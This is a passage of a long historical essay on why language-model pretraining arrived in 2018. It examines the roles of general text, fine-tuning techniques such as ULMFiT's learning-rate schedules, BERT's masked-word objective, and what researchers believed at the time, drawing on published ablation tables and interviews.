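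Howard also says that "no one quite realized" this before, which is wrong as stated. In June 2015, Kiros and colleagues trained Skip-Thought on novels, explaining that a large enough collection is "not biased towards any particular domain or application". Dai and Le cited that paper, so they knew of the approach. In 2017, TagLM used a news benchmark to help with other labelling tasks. Howard's criticism also fits McCann's system, CoVe, poorly, because CoVe learned from 7 million pairs of translated sentences, not from the text of the tasks it was meant to help. Its text also had to exist in two languages.

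A narrower claim survives, because none of the papers from 2015 to 2017 discussed earlier combined general text with full fine-tuning for understanding tasks.

The text did not have to be very general, either. Romance novels make up about a quarter of BookCorpus, and the later audit found duplicated books and a skewed mix of genres. The One Billion Word Benchmark contains only news. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) argue in *No News is Good News* that this makes it a poor measure of language modelling in general, and that the world knowledge in it grows more outdated over time. GPT and ELMo still succeeded with these two collections. Both contained a wide range of sentences that nobody had selected for a particular task, and text like that was easy to find.

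Howard and Ruder ran the comparisons needed to tell how much general text contributed to ULMFiT's results, though in separate experiments. The table combines them and shows the error rate in per cent on held-out training examples. TREC-6 contains about 5,500 short questions to sort into six types, and AG contains 120,000 news items to sort by topic.

| Text for language modelling | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
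|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Wikipedia only | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| The task's own text only | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| Wikipedia, then the task's own text | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Howard and Ruder label the third row "without pretraining", but its errors are so far below those in the first row that the network was presumably still trained as a language model on the task's text.

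General text matters most when the task supplies little text of its own. On film reviews and news, the task's own text helped more than Wikipedia. It lowered the IMDb error by 4.3 points on its own, against 2.9 for Wikipedia, and adding Wikipedia to it lowered the error by only another 0.6. On the short questions, Wikipedia alone cut the error by more than half, while the questions themselves, a few thousand single sentences, cut it by much less.

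Text from the task's domain remained valuable even after general pretraining. Pretrained on Wikipedia and fine-tuned on 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When Howard and Ruder also trained it on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled ones. Pretraining on text from the task's domain was therefore a sensible choice for Dai and Le on IMDb, where unlabelled reviews were plentiful, but it could not have worked for tasks with hardly any text, which a general method has to handle.

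Howard and Ruder also write that Dai and Le's approach needs "millions of in-domain documents" to perform well. That description fits Dai and Le's Rotten Tomatoes experiment with Amazon reviews. On IMDb, they used only the dataset's own 75,000 training reviews, and their language model had an error of 7.64%, compared with 5.30% for ULMFiT in a single direction. If pretraining on Wikipedia lowered the IMDb error by about 0.6 points, it accounts for roughly a quarter of the difference.

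The supply of text was therefore not what held pretraining back. Researchers could have combined general text with full fine-tuning by the end of 2015, but they had not decided to. Combining them probably mattered a good deal for tasks like TREC-6. It explains much less of the progress on IMDb, where most of the improvement over Dai and Le must have come from a better network and better ways of training it.

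## Know-how: did researchers lack a training recipe that worked?

Researchers may not have tried combining general text with full fine-tuning because fine-tuning looked unpromising. Howard and Ruder argue in the ULMFiT paper that the fine-tuning of language models was held back by "our lack of knowledge of how to train them effectively", not by the idea itself. Fine-tuned language models overfitted small datasets, memorising the labelled examples instead of learning something that carried over to new ones. They also suffered from catastrophic forgetting, in which training adjusted the weights to suit a few thousand labels and overwrote what the network had learned from millions of words.

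Howard and Ruder cite two earlier papers as evidence. In 2016 Mou and colleagues had found that fine-tuning failed between unrelated tasks, but they moved networks from one labelled task to another, so their result is weak evidence about language models. Howard and Ruder also criticise Dai and Le's method for needing millions of documents from the task's domain, though it did not need them on IMDb, and for overfitting with 10,000 labelled examples. The overfitting presumably refers to Rotten Tomatoes, with its 10,662 snippets, where language model pretraining raised the error. But the same method beat the best earlier system on 20 Newsgroups, which has only about 11,000 training emails. This suggests that 10,000 labels could be enough if the documents were long enough to learn from.

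### A language model that memorised less

ULMFiT used a language model that other researchers had designed to reduce overfitting. According to *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models*, Howard was looking for a network to transfer from when his friend Stephen Merity announced the AWD-LSTM. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) had applied many kinds of regularisation at once to a standard three-layer LSTM, making it harder for the network to memorise its training data.

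The usual method is dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training. It works badly on an LSTM's memory. If dropout erased half of the memory at every word, a given number would survive ten words about once in a thousand times. Merity and colleagues left the memory alone and removed weights instead. An LSTM computes each new state partly from the product U h_t−1, where h_t−1 is the previous state and U holds the recurrent weights. They replaced U with

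M ⊙ U

where M is a grid of random zeros and ones, half of each, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. They drew M once for each passage and kept it fixed from the first word to the last. Because this changes nothing inside the LSTM itself, it also works with Nvidia's fast ready-made LSTM code.

Their second main change was to average the weights over the later part of training instead of keeping the last ones:

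w = (w_T + w_T+1 + … + w_K) / (K − T + 1)

Here K is the final step, and T is the step at which perplexity on held-out text has not improved for several checks in a row. This kind of averaging dates from 1992, but it needed a good choice of T, and few people used it for neural networks.

LSTM language models had been performing well below their potential for years, which is good evidence that know-how was scarce. In 2014, an LSTM with 66 million weights reached a perplexity of 78.4 on the Penn Treebank. In the summer of 2017, Merity and colleagues reached 57.3 with the AWD-LSTM, which had 24 million weights. Its perplexity rose to 68.9 when they stopped randomly dropping recurrent weights during training, and to 63.7 when they used ordinary gradient descent instead of an averaged version. Melis and colleagues reached 58.3 that summer, mainly by searching systematically for good settings for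 a slightly modified LSTM.

ULMFiT could have worked without the AWD-LSTM, however. Howard and Ruder tried a language model of the same size with no dropout. Error on held-out training examples rose from 5.00% to 5.98% on IMDb, from 5.69% to 7.41% on the short questions of TREC-6, and from 5.38% to 5.76% on AG news. Removing dropout did hurt performance, but the results on IMDb and AG news, the two larger datasets, were still good.

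### ULMFiT's three stages

Howard and Ruder first trained the language model on Wikipedia. They then continued next-word prediction on the task's own text, so that the model could adapt to film reviews, for example. In the last stage they replaced the word-prediction layer with two new layers and trained the network as a classifier. A few words anywhere in a long review can decide its label, so the new layers received more than the final state h_T. They also received the maximum and the average of each unit over the document:

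h_c = [h_T, maxpool(H), meanpool(H)]

where H contains the states at as many words as fit in the processor's memory.

Howard and Ruder call the training of the classifier the most critical part. If the updates are too large, the network forgets. If they are too small, it learns slowly and ends up overfitting anyway. The learning rate η controls their size. In ordinary gradient descent, each step changes the weights θ by

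θ_t = θ_t−1 − η ∇J(θ)

where ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the error J grows fastest. ULMFiT modifies this in three ways.

**Discriminative learning rates** give each layer l its own rate:

θ_t^l = θ_t−1^l − η^l ∇_θ^l J(θ), with η^(l−1) = η^l / 2.6

If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.01, the next one down has about 0.0038 and the one below that about 0.0015. The lower layers, which hold the most general knowledge of the language, therefore change least.

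**Slanted triangular learning rates** rise quickly and then fall slowly. For a run of T steps, let cut = T × cut_frac, rounded down, be the step at which the rate peaks. Then

p = t / cut, if t < cut

p = 1 − (t − cut) / (cut × (1/cut_frac − 1)), otherwise

η_t = η_max × (1 + p × (ratio − 1)) / ratio

Howard and Ruder generally used cut_frac = 0.1, ratio = 32 and η_max = 0.01. In a run of 1,000 steps, the learning rate starts at 0.0003, peaks at 0.01 at step 100, falls to about 0.005 by step 550 and returns to 0.0003 at the end. The short rise moves the weights quickly to a suitable region, and the long decline refines them there.

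**Gradual unfreezing** applies only to the classifier. The researchers first train only the last layer and keep everything below it frozen. After each pass through the labelled data, they unfreeze the next layer down, until they are training the whole network.

ULMFiT succeeded with 100 labelled examples on news articles as well as film reviews. On AG news, it matched a network trained from scratch on 20 times as many labelled examples, or 50 times as many when ULMFiT could also use unlabelled text. Both comparisons are with Howard and Ruder's own network without pretraining, not with the best specialised system.

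### How much the special techniques added

The table shows the error rate, in per cent, on examples held out from the training set for different ways of training the classifier. The first two stages are the same in every row except the first.

| Classifier training | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| All layers at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
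| All layers, discriminative rates | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Gradual unfreezing, slanted triangular rates | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three techniques | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Plain fine-tuning of all layers delivered 62% of the total gain on IMDb, 70% on AG and 85% on TREC-6, which counts against the claim that fine-tuning failed without special care. But it would not have set a record on IMDb. Its error rate there was 6.87%, and the record was 5.9%. Averaging a forward and a backward model, which gained Howard and Ruder 0.5 to 0.7 points, would not have closed the gap.

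Special learning rates also helped in the second stage, which continues training the language model on the task's text. Without them, the error was 5.86% on IMDb instead of 5.00%. On TREC-6 it was 6.54%, slightly worse than skipping the stage (6.38%). Howard and Ruder don't report a run with plain training in both stages. If the increases in error from the two stages added up, the IMDb error would be about 7.7%, almost exactly the error of Dai and Le's language model in 2015. This comparison is only suggestive, because the increases may overlap and the two papers measured error on different reviews. Howard and Ruder also trained the plain classifier at only one learning rate, 0.001, and a better rate might have reduced its error.

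Gradual unfreezing did little on its own. Most of the extra gain came when the researchers also varied the learning rate, either between layers or over time. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard recalls that training just the last two layers came close to the best result, which also suggests that the exact unfreezing scheme was not essential.

A simpler way to limit forgetting was to stop training early. When Howard and Ruder fine-tuned all layers at once, the error reached its lowest point early, after one pass through the data on IMDb, and then rose. With ULMFiT, the error stayed level or kept falling over 50 passes. Stopping at the lowest point when fine-tuning all layers at once would have avoided most of the damage, and Dai and Le had already stopped training when the error on held-out examples began to rise.

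### GPT's plainer procedure

Five months after ULMFiT, Radford and colleagues called its learning scheme "intricate" and used almost none of it. They fine-tuned all of GPT's layers together at one learning rate, 0.0000625 for most tasks, with 32 examples in each step. Three passes through the labelled data were usually enough, which also left the network little time to forget what it had learned in pretraining. They kept the general shape of ULMFiT's slanted triangle, with the rate rising over the first 0.2% of training and then falling in a straight line.

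They made one addition. During fine-tuning the network kept predicting the next word as well as the label, and training maximised

L₃ = L₂ + 0.5 × L₁

where L₂ is the log-probability of the correct labels and L₁ that of the words in the task's text. Ramachandran and colleagues had done much the same for translation in 2016. GPT turned out not to need it. Without the extra term, the average over eight tasks rose from 74.7 to 75.0. The term helped on the larger datasets, such as MultiNLI (81.8 against 81.1), and mostly hurt on the smaller ones.

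A plain fine-tuning procedure worked on a large pretrained transformer, but it worked least well on small labelled datasets, as Howard and Ruder would have predicted. GPT scored below earlier systems on RTE, an entailment dataset with about 2,500 labelled examples (56.0 against 61.7), and on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset with about 3,500 (82.3 against 86.0). OpenAI expected "substantial improvements" from techniques like those in ULMFiT.

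BERT got the improvements without them. The smaller BERT, which has about as many weights as GPT, scored 66.4 on RTE and 88.9 on MRPC. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned all layers at the same learning rate for a few passes over the training data, as Radford and colleagues had, but they picked the best of four learning rates for each task. For most tasks they recommend trying two batch sizes, three learning rates and two, three or four passes. That makes 18 combinations, each taking at most a few hours on one graphics processor, so by late 2018 fine-tuning, which had been difficult, needed only a short search over settings.

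Larger models also did better. Devlin and colleagues trained BERTs of different sizes and found that accuracy on MRPC, a small dataset, rose from 79.8% with three layers to 86.7% with twelve and 87.8% with 24. They thought the largest model avoided overfitting because fine-tuning adds very few weights that must be learned from scratch. However, fine-tuning the larger BERT was "sometimes unstable" on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the best run.

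Better pretraining therefore probably replaced most of what the special techniques did, although none of these papers compares the two on the same network. The techniques remained in use as optional extras. *Large Scale Legal Text Classification Using Transformer Models* (2020) lists them as tricks for improving performance, and *Turkish Text Classification* (2021) reports using all three on a Turkish BERT.

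Missing know-how is therefore a fair explanation of why LSTM-based fine-tuning did not set more records before 2018, but it explains the jump that GPT and BERT produced poorly. It also has trouble explaining the date, because nothing in ULMFiT's learning rates depended on a 2017 discovery, and each experiment was small enough to run on a single 2015 graphics card. Researchers could have worked out the recipe earlier if they had been motivated enough to look for it.

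### Predicting hidden words

Radford and colleagues thought that nobody was sure how to transfer a pretrained network, and also that nobody was sure what it should learn to predict. Ruder later came to a similar view, which differed from the diagnosis in the ULMFiT paper. According to KDnuggets' *More Effective Transfer Learning for NLP* (2018), he blamed the delay on the lack of an established dataset and training task.

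BERT was trained with masked language modelling, in which the network predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. In slides on BERT, Devlin and colleagues give two reasons why earlier language models worked in only one direction. The first is that multiplying the predicted probabilities of successive words gives a proper probability for the whole sentence. Speech recognition and translation systems need this probability to choose between candidate sentences, but a network that will later classify texts does not.

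The second reason is that reading in both directions can leak the answer to the network. Suppose a two-layer network reads "It was a very funny movie" in both directions and has to predict "movie". In the first layer, the vector for "funny" takes in information from "movie". In the second layer, the network uses that vector to predict "movie", so it could score perfectly by copying the answer, without learning anything about language.

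Hiding the word removes the answer from the input. In a passage of 512 tokens, BERT's procedure picks 15%, or about 77. It replaces some 61 of them with a blank symbol and about 8 with random tokens, and leaves about 8 as they are. Training then minimises

L = − Σ log p(x_i | x̃), summed over the chosen positions i

where x̃ is the altered passage and x_i the original token. The network can't tell which of the visible words are wrong or which it will have to predict, so it has to form a useful vector for every one. Devlin and colleagues settled on 15% because hiding fewer words makes training too expensive, while hiding more leaves too little context.

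The mixture hardly matters for fine-tuning. MultiNLI accuracy was 84.2% with the standard mixture, 84.3% when every chosen token was replaced with a blank, and 83.6% when each was replaced with a random token. The mixture mattered more when the researchers froze the network and used its outputs to find names, where using only blanks lowered F1 from 94.9 to 94.0.

Devlin and colleagues compared the smaller BERT with a left-to-right version and with a version trained only to predict hidden words. Their figures are for development data.

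| Version | MultiNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words and next-sentence task | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Hidden words only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, with a bidirectional LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of hiding words, which is about ten points on SQuAD, nine on paraphrases (MRPC), and two or less on the other tasks. SQuAD is a special case because the system has to mark where an answer starts and ends, and a left-to-right network must judge each word before seeing the next. Adding an untrained LSTM that ran in both directions recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points, so most of the loss on SQuAD came from missing context when answering rather than from poorer pretraining. The same LSTM lowered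 the score on MRPC.

Devlin and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative, an ELMo-style pair of transformers, one reading left to right and the other right to left. They argue that it would need twice as much computation and that the right-to-left half would read the passage before the question. These objections are sensible, but without a test we don't know how much of BERT's advantage such a pair would have captured. The value of BERT's next-sentence task is also somewhat uncertain. The task appears to add 3.5 points on QNLI, but *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that later work dropped it because its effect was insignificant.

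### Could someone have hidden words in 2015?

The idea of filling in missing words was old. In 1953 Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze test, which measures a text's readability by having people fill in missing words. In 2008 Vincent and colleagues trained denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore all of a corrupted input. In 2013 word2vec learned its vectors from the words to the left and right. In 2016 Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan published context2vec, which used LSTMs to predict a single word from the words on both sides. In January 2018 Dai himself co-wrote a paper with Fedus and Goodfellow on generating text by filling in blanks. Howard calls masking words "the obvious thing", and his students had already trained networks to fill in missing squares of medical images.

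Context2vec came closest to BERT, but it used the network only to supply frozen features, and it combined the two reading directions only at the end instead of in every layer. The paper also reported that widening the network from 200 units to 600 helped, while widening it to 1,000 did not. These results did not show how a far larger version might perform.

A team in 2015 could therefore have trained an LSTM to predict hidden words, and BiGS later showed that this objective does not depend on attention. The benefit is less clear. The network gets an error signal at only 15% of the words, whereas Dai and Le valued pretraining partly because it supplied a signal at every word. In BERT's ablation, hiding words added only half a point on the sentiment task, so researchers who tested on film reviews, as most did in 2015, could easily have concluded that the method wasn't worth using.

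### The other techniques and their dates

| Technique | What it does | Public by | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout for LSTMs | Limits memorising without wiping the memory | 2014, improved by 2016 | ULMFiT |
| Adam | Adjusts the size of each weight's updates | December 2014 | ULMFiT's fine-tuning, GPT, BERT |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into pieces | August 2015 | GPT |
| GELU | A smoother version of a standard function inside each layer | June 2016 | GPT, BERT |
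| WordPiece, in the version BERT used | Splits rare words into pieces | September 2016 | BERT |
| Corrected weight decay | Keeps weights small when training with Adam | November 2017 | GPT, BERT |

Of these, only Adam was clearly necessary for GPT and BERT, because transformers train badly with simpler optimizers, and it predates Dai and Le's paper. Merity and colleagues report that plain gradient descent had worked better than Adam for LSTM language models, so ULMFiT's pretraining did not depend on Adam.

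Subword vocabularies let a network handle any word with a limited list of entries. BERT's has 30,000, and it splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". Without one, a general system has to replace rare words with a marker or work with single characters, which makes the text much longer. Either would have hurt results, but ULMFiT succeeded with whole words, and byte-pair encoding, a method for building subword vocabularies, was public three months before Dai and Le's paper. None of the 2018 papers tested GELU or the corrected weight decay separately. Both are small refinements of methods that already worked, so it would be surprising if pretraining's success had depended on either.

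New software made the work easier for small groups. Google released TensorFlow, its library for building neural networks, in November 2015, and Nvidia added LSTM routines to its cuDNN library in 2016. Merity and colleagues say that such routines can be many times faster than simple LSTM code. But Dai and Le had trained their LSTMs for half a million steps before either release.

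## Research attention: what the field was working on instead

By the end of 2016, a small team had access to nearly everything ULMFiT used. General text was free, Nvidia had released fast LSTM code, and Dai and Le had published a way to fine-tune a language model. The main exception was the AWD-LSTM of August 2017, and Howard and Ruder's tests suggest they could have managed without it. So perhaps there was no technical barrier to the general method. Researchers may not have tried the combination because they expected it to fail, or because other work was better rewarded.

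This explanation is easy to misuse, since one could say that any untried idea lacked attention. It is more credible if researchers at the time had reasons to doubt pretraining, and if the method worked soon after someone tried it. It also has to account for only a short delay, since ULMFiT came 26 months after Dai and Le's paper and only five months after the AWD-LSTM.

### Word vectors, sentence vectors and task models

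Word vectors were the great success of 2013 and 2014. Google's researchers reported that word2vec could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day, and anyone could improve an existing system by swapping them into its bottom layer. They also made an attractive demonstration, because arithmetic on the vectors gave sensible answers:

v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen)

*On word embeddings*, the first post in a series on Ruder's website, set out to examine whether the "hype" was warranted. For researchers who wanted more from unlabelled text, the obvious next step was to make better word vectors. How to use those vectors was a separate problem, and Erdem (2022) describes the usual answer as "a lot of task specific models slapped on top" in *Pretraining Language Models*, lecture slides that borrow heavily from one of Radford's lectures.

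A second group of researchers wanted one fixed vector for each sentence. Le himself had proposed vectors for whole paragraphs with Tomas Mikolov in 2014, and Skip-Thought followed in 2015. To compare sentence vectors fairly, researchers usually froze them and trained a simple classifier on top. This was a reasonable way to measure a vector's quality, but it ruled out fine-tuning. In 2017 Conneau and colleagues at Facebook found that a network trained on SNLI's entailment labels produced better sentence vectors than Skip-Thought, which made unlabelled text look like weaker training data.

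Most of the visible competition was over new architectures for individual tasks. SNLI and SQuAD had enough labelled examples to train a large network from scratch, and a team could take the lead on either with a better way of matching two pieces of text. Much of this work used attention, so it helped develop the mechanism that Vaswani and colleagues later used to build the transformer. But it gave researchers little reason to look for one network that would serve every task.

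The field also had fewer people to try new ideas. In *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023), a recorded conversation, OpenAI co-founder Sutskever estimates that there were 100 to 1,000 times fewer researchers in early 2016. The upper figure seems too high if he means everyone who trained neural networks, but in a much smaller field a promising combination could more easily go untried for two years.

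### Evidence that reuse would fail

In March 2016, four months after Dai and Le's paper, *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* gave researchers good reason to expect little from reusing whole networks. Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) trained a network on a large labelled dataset, copied its weights into a network for a smaller task, and continued training there. They trained an LSTM to classify sentiment on 550,000 labelled examples, then transferred it either to 8,500 other film snippets or to 4,800 questions that it had to sort into six types. They trained a convolutional network to classify entailment on SNLI, then transferred it either to SICK, a small entailment dataset, or to a small paraphrase dataset.

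The table gives accuracy in per cent. In every column, the network started with either word2vec vectors or vectors already adjusted by training on the larger task, and fine-tuning could change whatever was copied.

| Transfer | Nothing copied | Word vectors copied | Word vectors and hidden layer copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment to sentiment | 75.1 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| Sentiment to question types | 90.8 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
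| Entailment to entailment | 70.9 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Entailment to paraphrase | 69.0 | 69.9 | 68.8 |

Copying the hidden layer helped a good deal when the new task had the same labels as the old one. When the tasks differed, it brought nothing. With the copied layers frozen, accuracy on question types fell to 55.6%, and on paraphrases the network did slightly worse than it would have by always giving the commoner answer. Mou and colleagues also trained on both tasks at once, minimising

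J = λ J_target + (1 − λ) J_source

where each J is the error on one task and λ sets the balance between them. The pattern was the same.

Researchers later returned to a well-known success from 2008, when Collobert and Weston trained one network on several labelling tasks. Most of the gain had come from word vectors learned from unlabelled text. Once a network had those vectors, training it on the labelled tasks together improved accuracy by only 0.04 to 0.21 points.

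The experiments were careful but narrow. Mou and colleagues state that they studied "supervised pretraining", meaning transfer from a labelled task, and their hidden layers had only 100 units. Keeping track of whether a question asks for a place or a number helps a network predict the next word, because the words that follow depend on it, but it doesn't help a network separate good reviews from bad ones. There was a hint of this in the 2008 comparison, where the part that carried over was what the network had learned from unlabelled text.

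Later results on the same data support that reading. The question dataset is the one Howard and Ruder call TREC-6, and pretraining on Wikipedia cut the error on it by more than half. The paraphrase dataset is MRPC, on which BERT later set records. Even the finding about labelled tasks now looks too pessimistic. *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020) covered 33 tasks and found larger benefits from transfer than earlier work had suggested, especially when the new task had few examples. But nobody had those results in 2016, and a researcher who read Mou's paper then could sensibly have given reuse a low priority.

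Language models had a poor reputation. Erdem quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who wrote in 1969 that the "probability of a sentence" was an "entirely useless" notion. Engineers did use such probabilities in speech recognition and translation, for instance to choose "recognize speech" over "wreck a nice beach" in a transcript, but as an aid to those tasks rather than a route to understanding language.

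In Stanford's recorded seminar *Transformers in Language*, an OpenAI researcher explains why learning from unlabelled text looked "a lot scarier" than learning from labels. Training improves the network at something other than the task people care about, so that task may not benefit. Next-word prediction also seems a very local skill, which a model could acquire from short-range word statistics. He answers that a model would need to have followed the plot of a mystery novel to predict the name that comes after "the culprit was".

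The example shows that perfect prediction requires understanding, but not that training will produce any. If the novel has 100,000 words, the culprit's name is one of 100,000 predictions, and a model that gets it wrong every time can still have an excellent perplexity. So before the experiments of 2017 and 2018, Dai and Le were reasonable to worry that the objective was too short-sighted.

### The precedent in computer vision

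Computer vision researchers had been reusing trained networks on new tasks for years. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in the ImageNet competition, in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2014 Donahue and colleagues had shown that a simple classifier trained on the frozen outputs of such a network could beat specialised systems on other visual tasks. The same year Yosinski and colleagues copied different numbers of layers between networks. They found that copying worked less well for higher layers and for more distant tasks, but that even layers from a distant task were a better start than random weights.

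*NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, an essay later published on Ruder's website, compares learning only word vectors to learning only to detect edges, and pretraining a whole network to learning everything from edges up to shapes and objects. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard says he was surprised that people saw the results in vision and did not expect the same elsewhere. He attributes this to a lack of imagination.

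Researchers had arguments for treating language differently from vision. Mou and colleagues pointed out that pixels are low-level signals that vary smoothly, so almost any visual task needs the same detectors for edges and patches of colour. Words are separate symbols that already carry meaning, and neighbouring words share less information than neighbouring pixels do. On this view, a language network starts to specialise in its task almost at the bottom layer, which leaves little for another task to reuse, and their results were consistent with this.

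Other researchers accepted the analogy but took it too literally. ImageNet networks learn from over a million labels, so these researchers looked for a labelled dataset that could play the same role for language. Conneau and colleagues proposed SNLI, explicitly drawing the comparison with ImageNet. McCann and colleagues at Salesforce proposed translation. Their system, CoVe, appended a translation encoder's output for each word to that word's GloVe vector. Mou's experiments also followed vision in transferring from a large labelled dataset to a small one. Unlabelled text eventually worked best, but the example of ImageNet gave researchers no particular reason to try it.

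The success of AlexNet probably strengthened the field's preference for labelled data. Sutskever, one of its creators, recalls concluding around 2010 that neural networks would make real progress through supervised learning. He reasoned that a large, deep network could represent a good solution to a hard problem, and that a big labelled dataset and enough computation would find it. He was right, and for several years most of the best results in the field came from this approach.

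### What the people involved remember

Howard gives the most direct testimony that low expectations delayed the recipe. In Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning*, a podcast interview from about five years after ULMFiT, he says he put off the experiment because every friend he asked in the field told him it definitely would not work. They told him that language was far more complicated than vision, and that a network that saw only text could never connect words to the things they stood for. Stephen Merity, who had built both the AWD-LSTM and the Wikipedia dataset, also doubted the idea when Howard suggested combining the two. When Howard ran the experiment, he had a record result on IMDb within hours.

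If Howard remembers correctly, the record on the first attempt is the best evidence that pretraining came late because researchers were working on other things. A method that sets a record on its first attempt did not need a better chip or years of tuning. Howard was not starting from scratch, though, because the attempt drew on a year of work on fine-tuning image networks at fast.ai, the teaching organisation he had founded with Rachel Thomas.

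However, Howard tends to overstate how alone he was. He told Latent Space that "everybody hated fine tuning" in the years after ULMFiT, especially once GPT had shown what a model could do without it. But BERT depended on fine-tuning, and researchers adopted it almost immediately. By December, two months after BERT appeared, Kitaev and Klein (2018) had added it to a grammatical parser and reported the best results to date for 11 languages. The people Howard asked were probably pessimistic, but it seems less likely that the whole field was.

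Howard also told Latent Space about a remark by Alec Radford, GPT's first author. After GPT came out, Howard arranged a joint conversation with a *New York Times* reporter. According to Howard, Radford said he had been fairly sure that pretraining on a large general corpus would not work, so he had not tried it until he read about ULMFiT. This account is second-hand, and Howard is one of the two people with a claim to the credit.

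Other evidence only partly fits the remark. Radford's 2018 announcement of GPT, which the podcast's host reads out, names CoVe, ELMo and ULMFiT as inspirations. But in April 2017, nine months before ULMFiT, Radford and colleagues had already listed a broader mix of text among the next steps after the sentiment neuron. Neil, introducing a *New Yorker* article on OpenAI's chief executive, says Radford experimented with the transformer in 2017, soon after Google published it, and chose about 7,000 unpublished books as training text. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, draws on a *Wired* feature and similarly describes Radford as working continuously on a generative language model.

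Sutskever doesn't mention ULMFiT in his account. He says the sentiment neuron persuaded OpenAI that prediction was worth pursuing, and that when the transformer came out, "we immediately went, oh my God, this is the thing". Both accounts could be true if Radford was already training transformers on books and ULMFiT convinced him that fine-tuning such a model would work well on many tasks. ULMFiT would then have encouraged the GPT project rather than started it. Radford's dated notes or code would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

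Sutskever does agree with Howard that belief was the obstacle. He says the hard part was to realise that predicting the next token was "a worthwhile goal at all", and that because this was not obvious, "people weren't doing it". His own reason for believing it came from data compression. A model that predicts text can also store it, and the number of bits it needs is

bits = − Σ log₂ p(t_i | t_1, …, t_i−1)

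The higher the probability a language model gives a word, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. Before 2016, the best perplexity for a single model on the One Billion Word Benchmark was 51.3, which corresponds to an average of log₂ 51.3, or about 5.7, bits per word. Jozefowicz and colleagues reduced the perplexity to 30.0, or about 4.9 bits per word. For 800 million words of similar text, that would shrink the compressed file from about 570 megabytes to 490, not counting the size of the model. Sutskever reasoned that a network can keep shrinking the file only by finding more of the regularities in the text, and that those regularities include what the text means.

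His statement that nobody in 2016 had "any clue" about learning from unlabelled data goes too far, since Dai and Le had published a working example the year before. Howard did not know of their paper when he started. He assumes that using general text "probably just didn't occur to them", though he admits he never asked Le. The idea must have occurred to them before publication, because one of their reviewers asked about Wikipedia.

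The ELMo team does not appear to have shared the pessimism that Howard met. By spring 2017 Peters and colleagues had used a language model trained on general news to set a record for finding names in text, and they later extended the approach to six tasks. At Salesforce, McCann was also looking for something better than word vectors. The claim that the field neglected pretraining is most plausible for 2015 and 2016, because during 2017 at least four groups were reusing pretrained networks for other language tasks.

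Researchers' incentives mattered as well as their beliefs. Devlin thinks reviewers would have rejected an expensive method that brought only a small gain. Howard cared little about reviewers and preferred to put his results into courses and software. He says in the podcast that ULMFiT became a paper only because Ruder saw the course, offered to write it up and wanted it for his doctorate. A researcher who depended on publications would have risked more by spending months on a method that colleagues expected to fail.

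### Could anyone have seen a general gain?

A field can also overlook a method because the field has no test that shows the method's benefit. The language understanding benchmarks that made the 2018 systems famous were fairly new, but many of the other tests were older.

| Test | Public since | Used to test |
|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC-6) | 2002 | ULMFiT |
| Finding names (CoNLL-2003) | 2003 | ELMo, BERT |
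| Paraphrases in news (MRPC) | 2005 | GPT, BERT |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 2011 | ULMFiT |
| Sentiment of single sentences (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 2013 | ELMo, GPT, BERT |
| Entailment between captions (SNLI) | August 2015 | ELMo, GPT |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | June 2016 | ELMo, BERT |
| Entailment across genres (MultiNLI) | April 2017 | GPT, BERT |
| Nine tasks in one score (GLUE) | April 2018 | GPT, BERT |

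All six of ULMFiT's datasets and five of the six used to test ELMo were public by the end of 2015. ELMo's sixth, SQuAD, followed in June 2016. A team could therefore have demonstrated either method about 18 months before anyone did. Researchers were also already testing one network on many problems. In 2015, Kiros and colleagues evaluated Skip-Thought on eight varied tasks.

GLUE made improvements across many tasks easier to notice by providing a single score and a public ranking. It included tasks with little training data, to favour systems that carried knowledge from one task to another. But GLUE probably drew more attention to BERT's improvement without increasing it, since Devlin and colleagues could have shown the same improvement on SQuAD and the individual datasets.

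The big labelled datasets of 2015 to 2017 may even have drawn attention away from pretraining, because it helps least on datasets like these. In Radford and colleagues' comparison, pretraining added about 6 points on MultiNLI, a large dataset, but 51 on the similarity task STS-B, which has fewer than 6,000 training examples. Someone who tried the method in 2016 on SNLI, which has 550,000 training pairs, would have picked one of the tests least likely to show its benefit.

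### Independent discoveries

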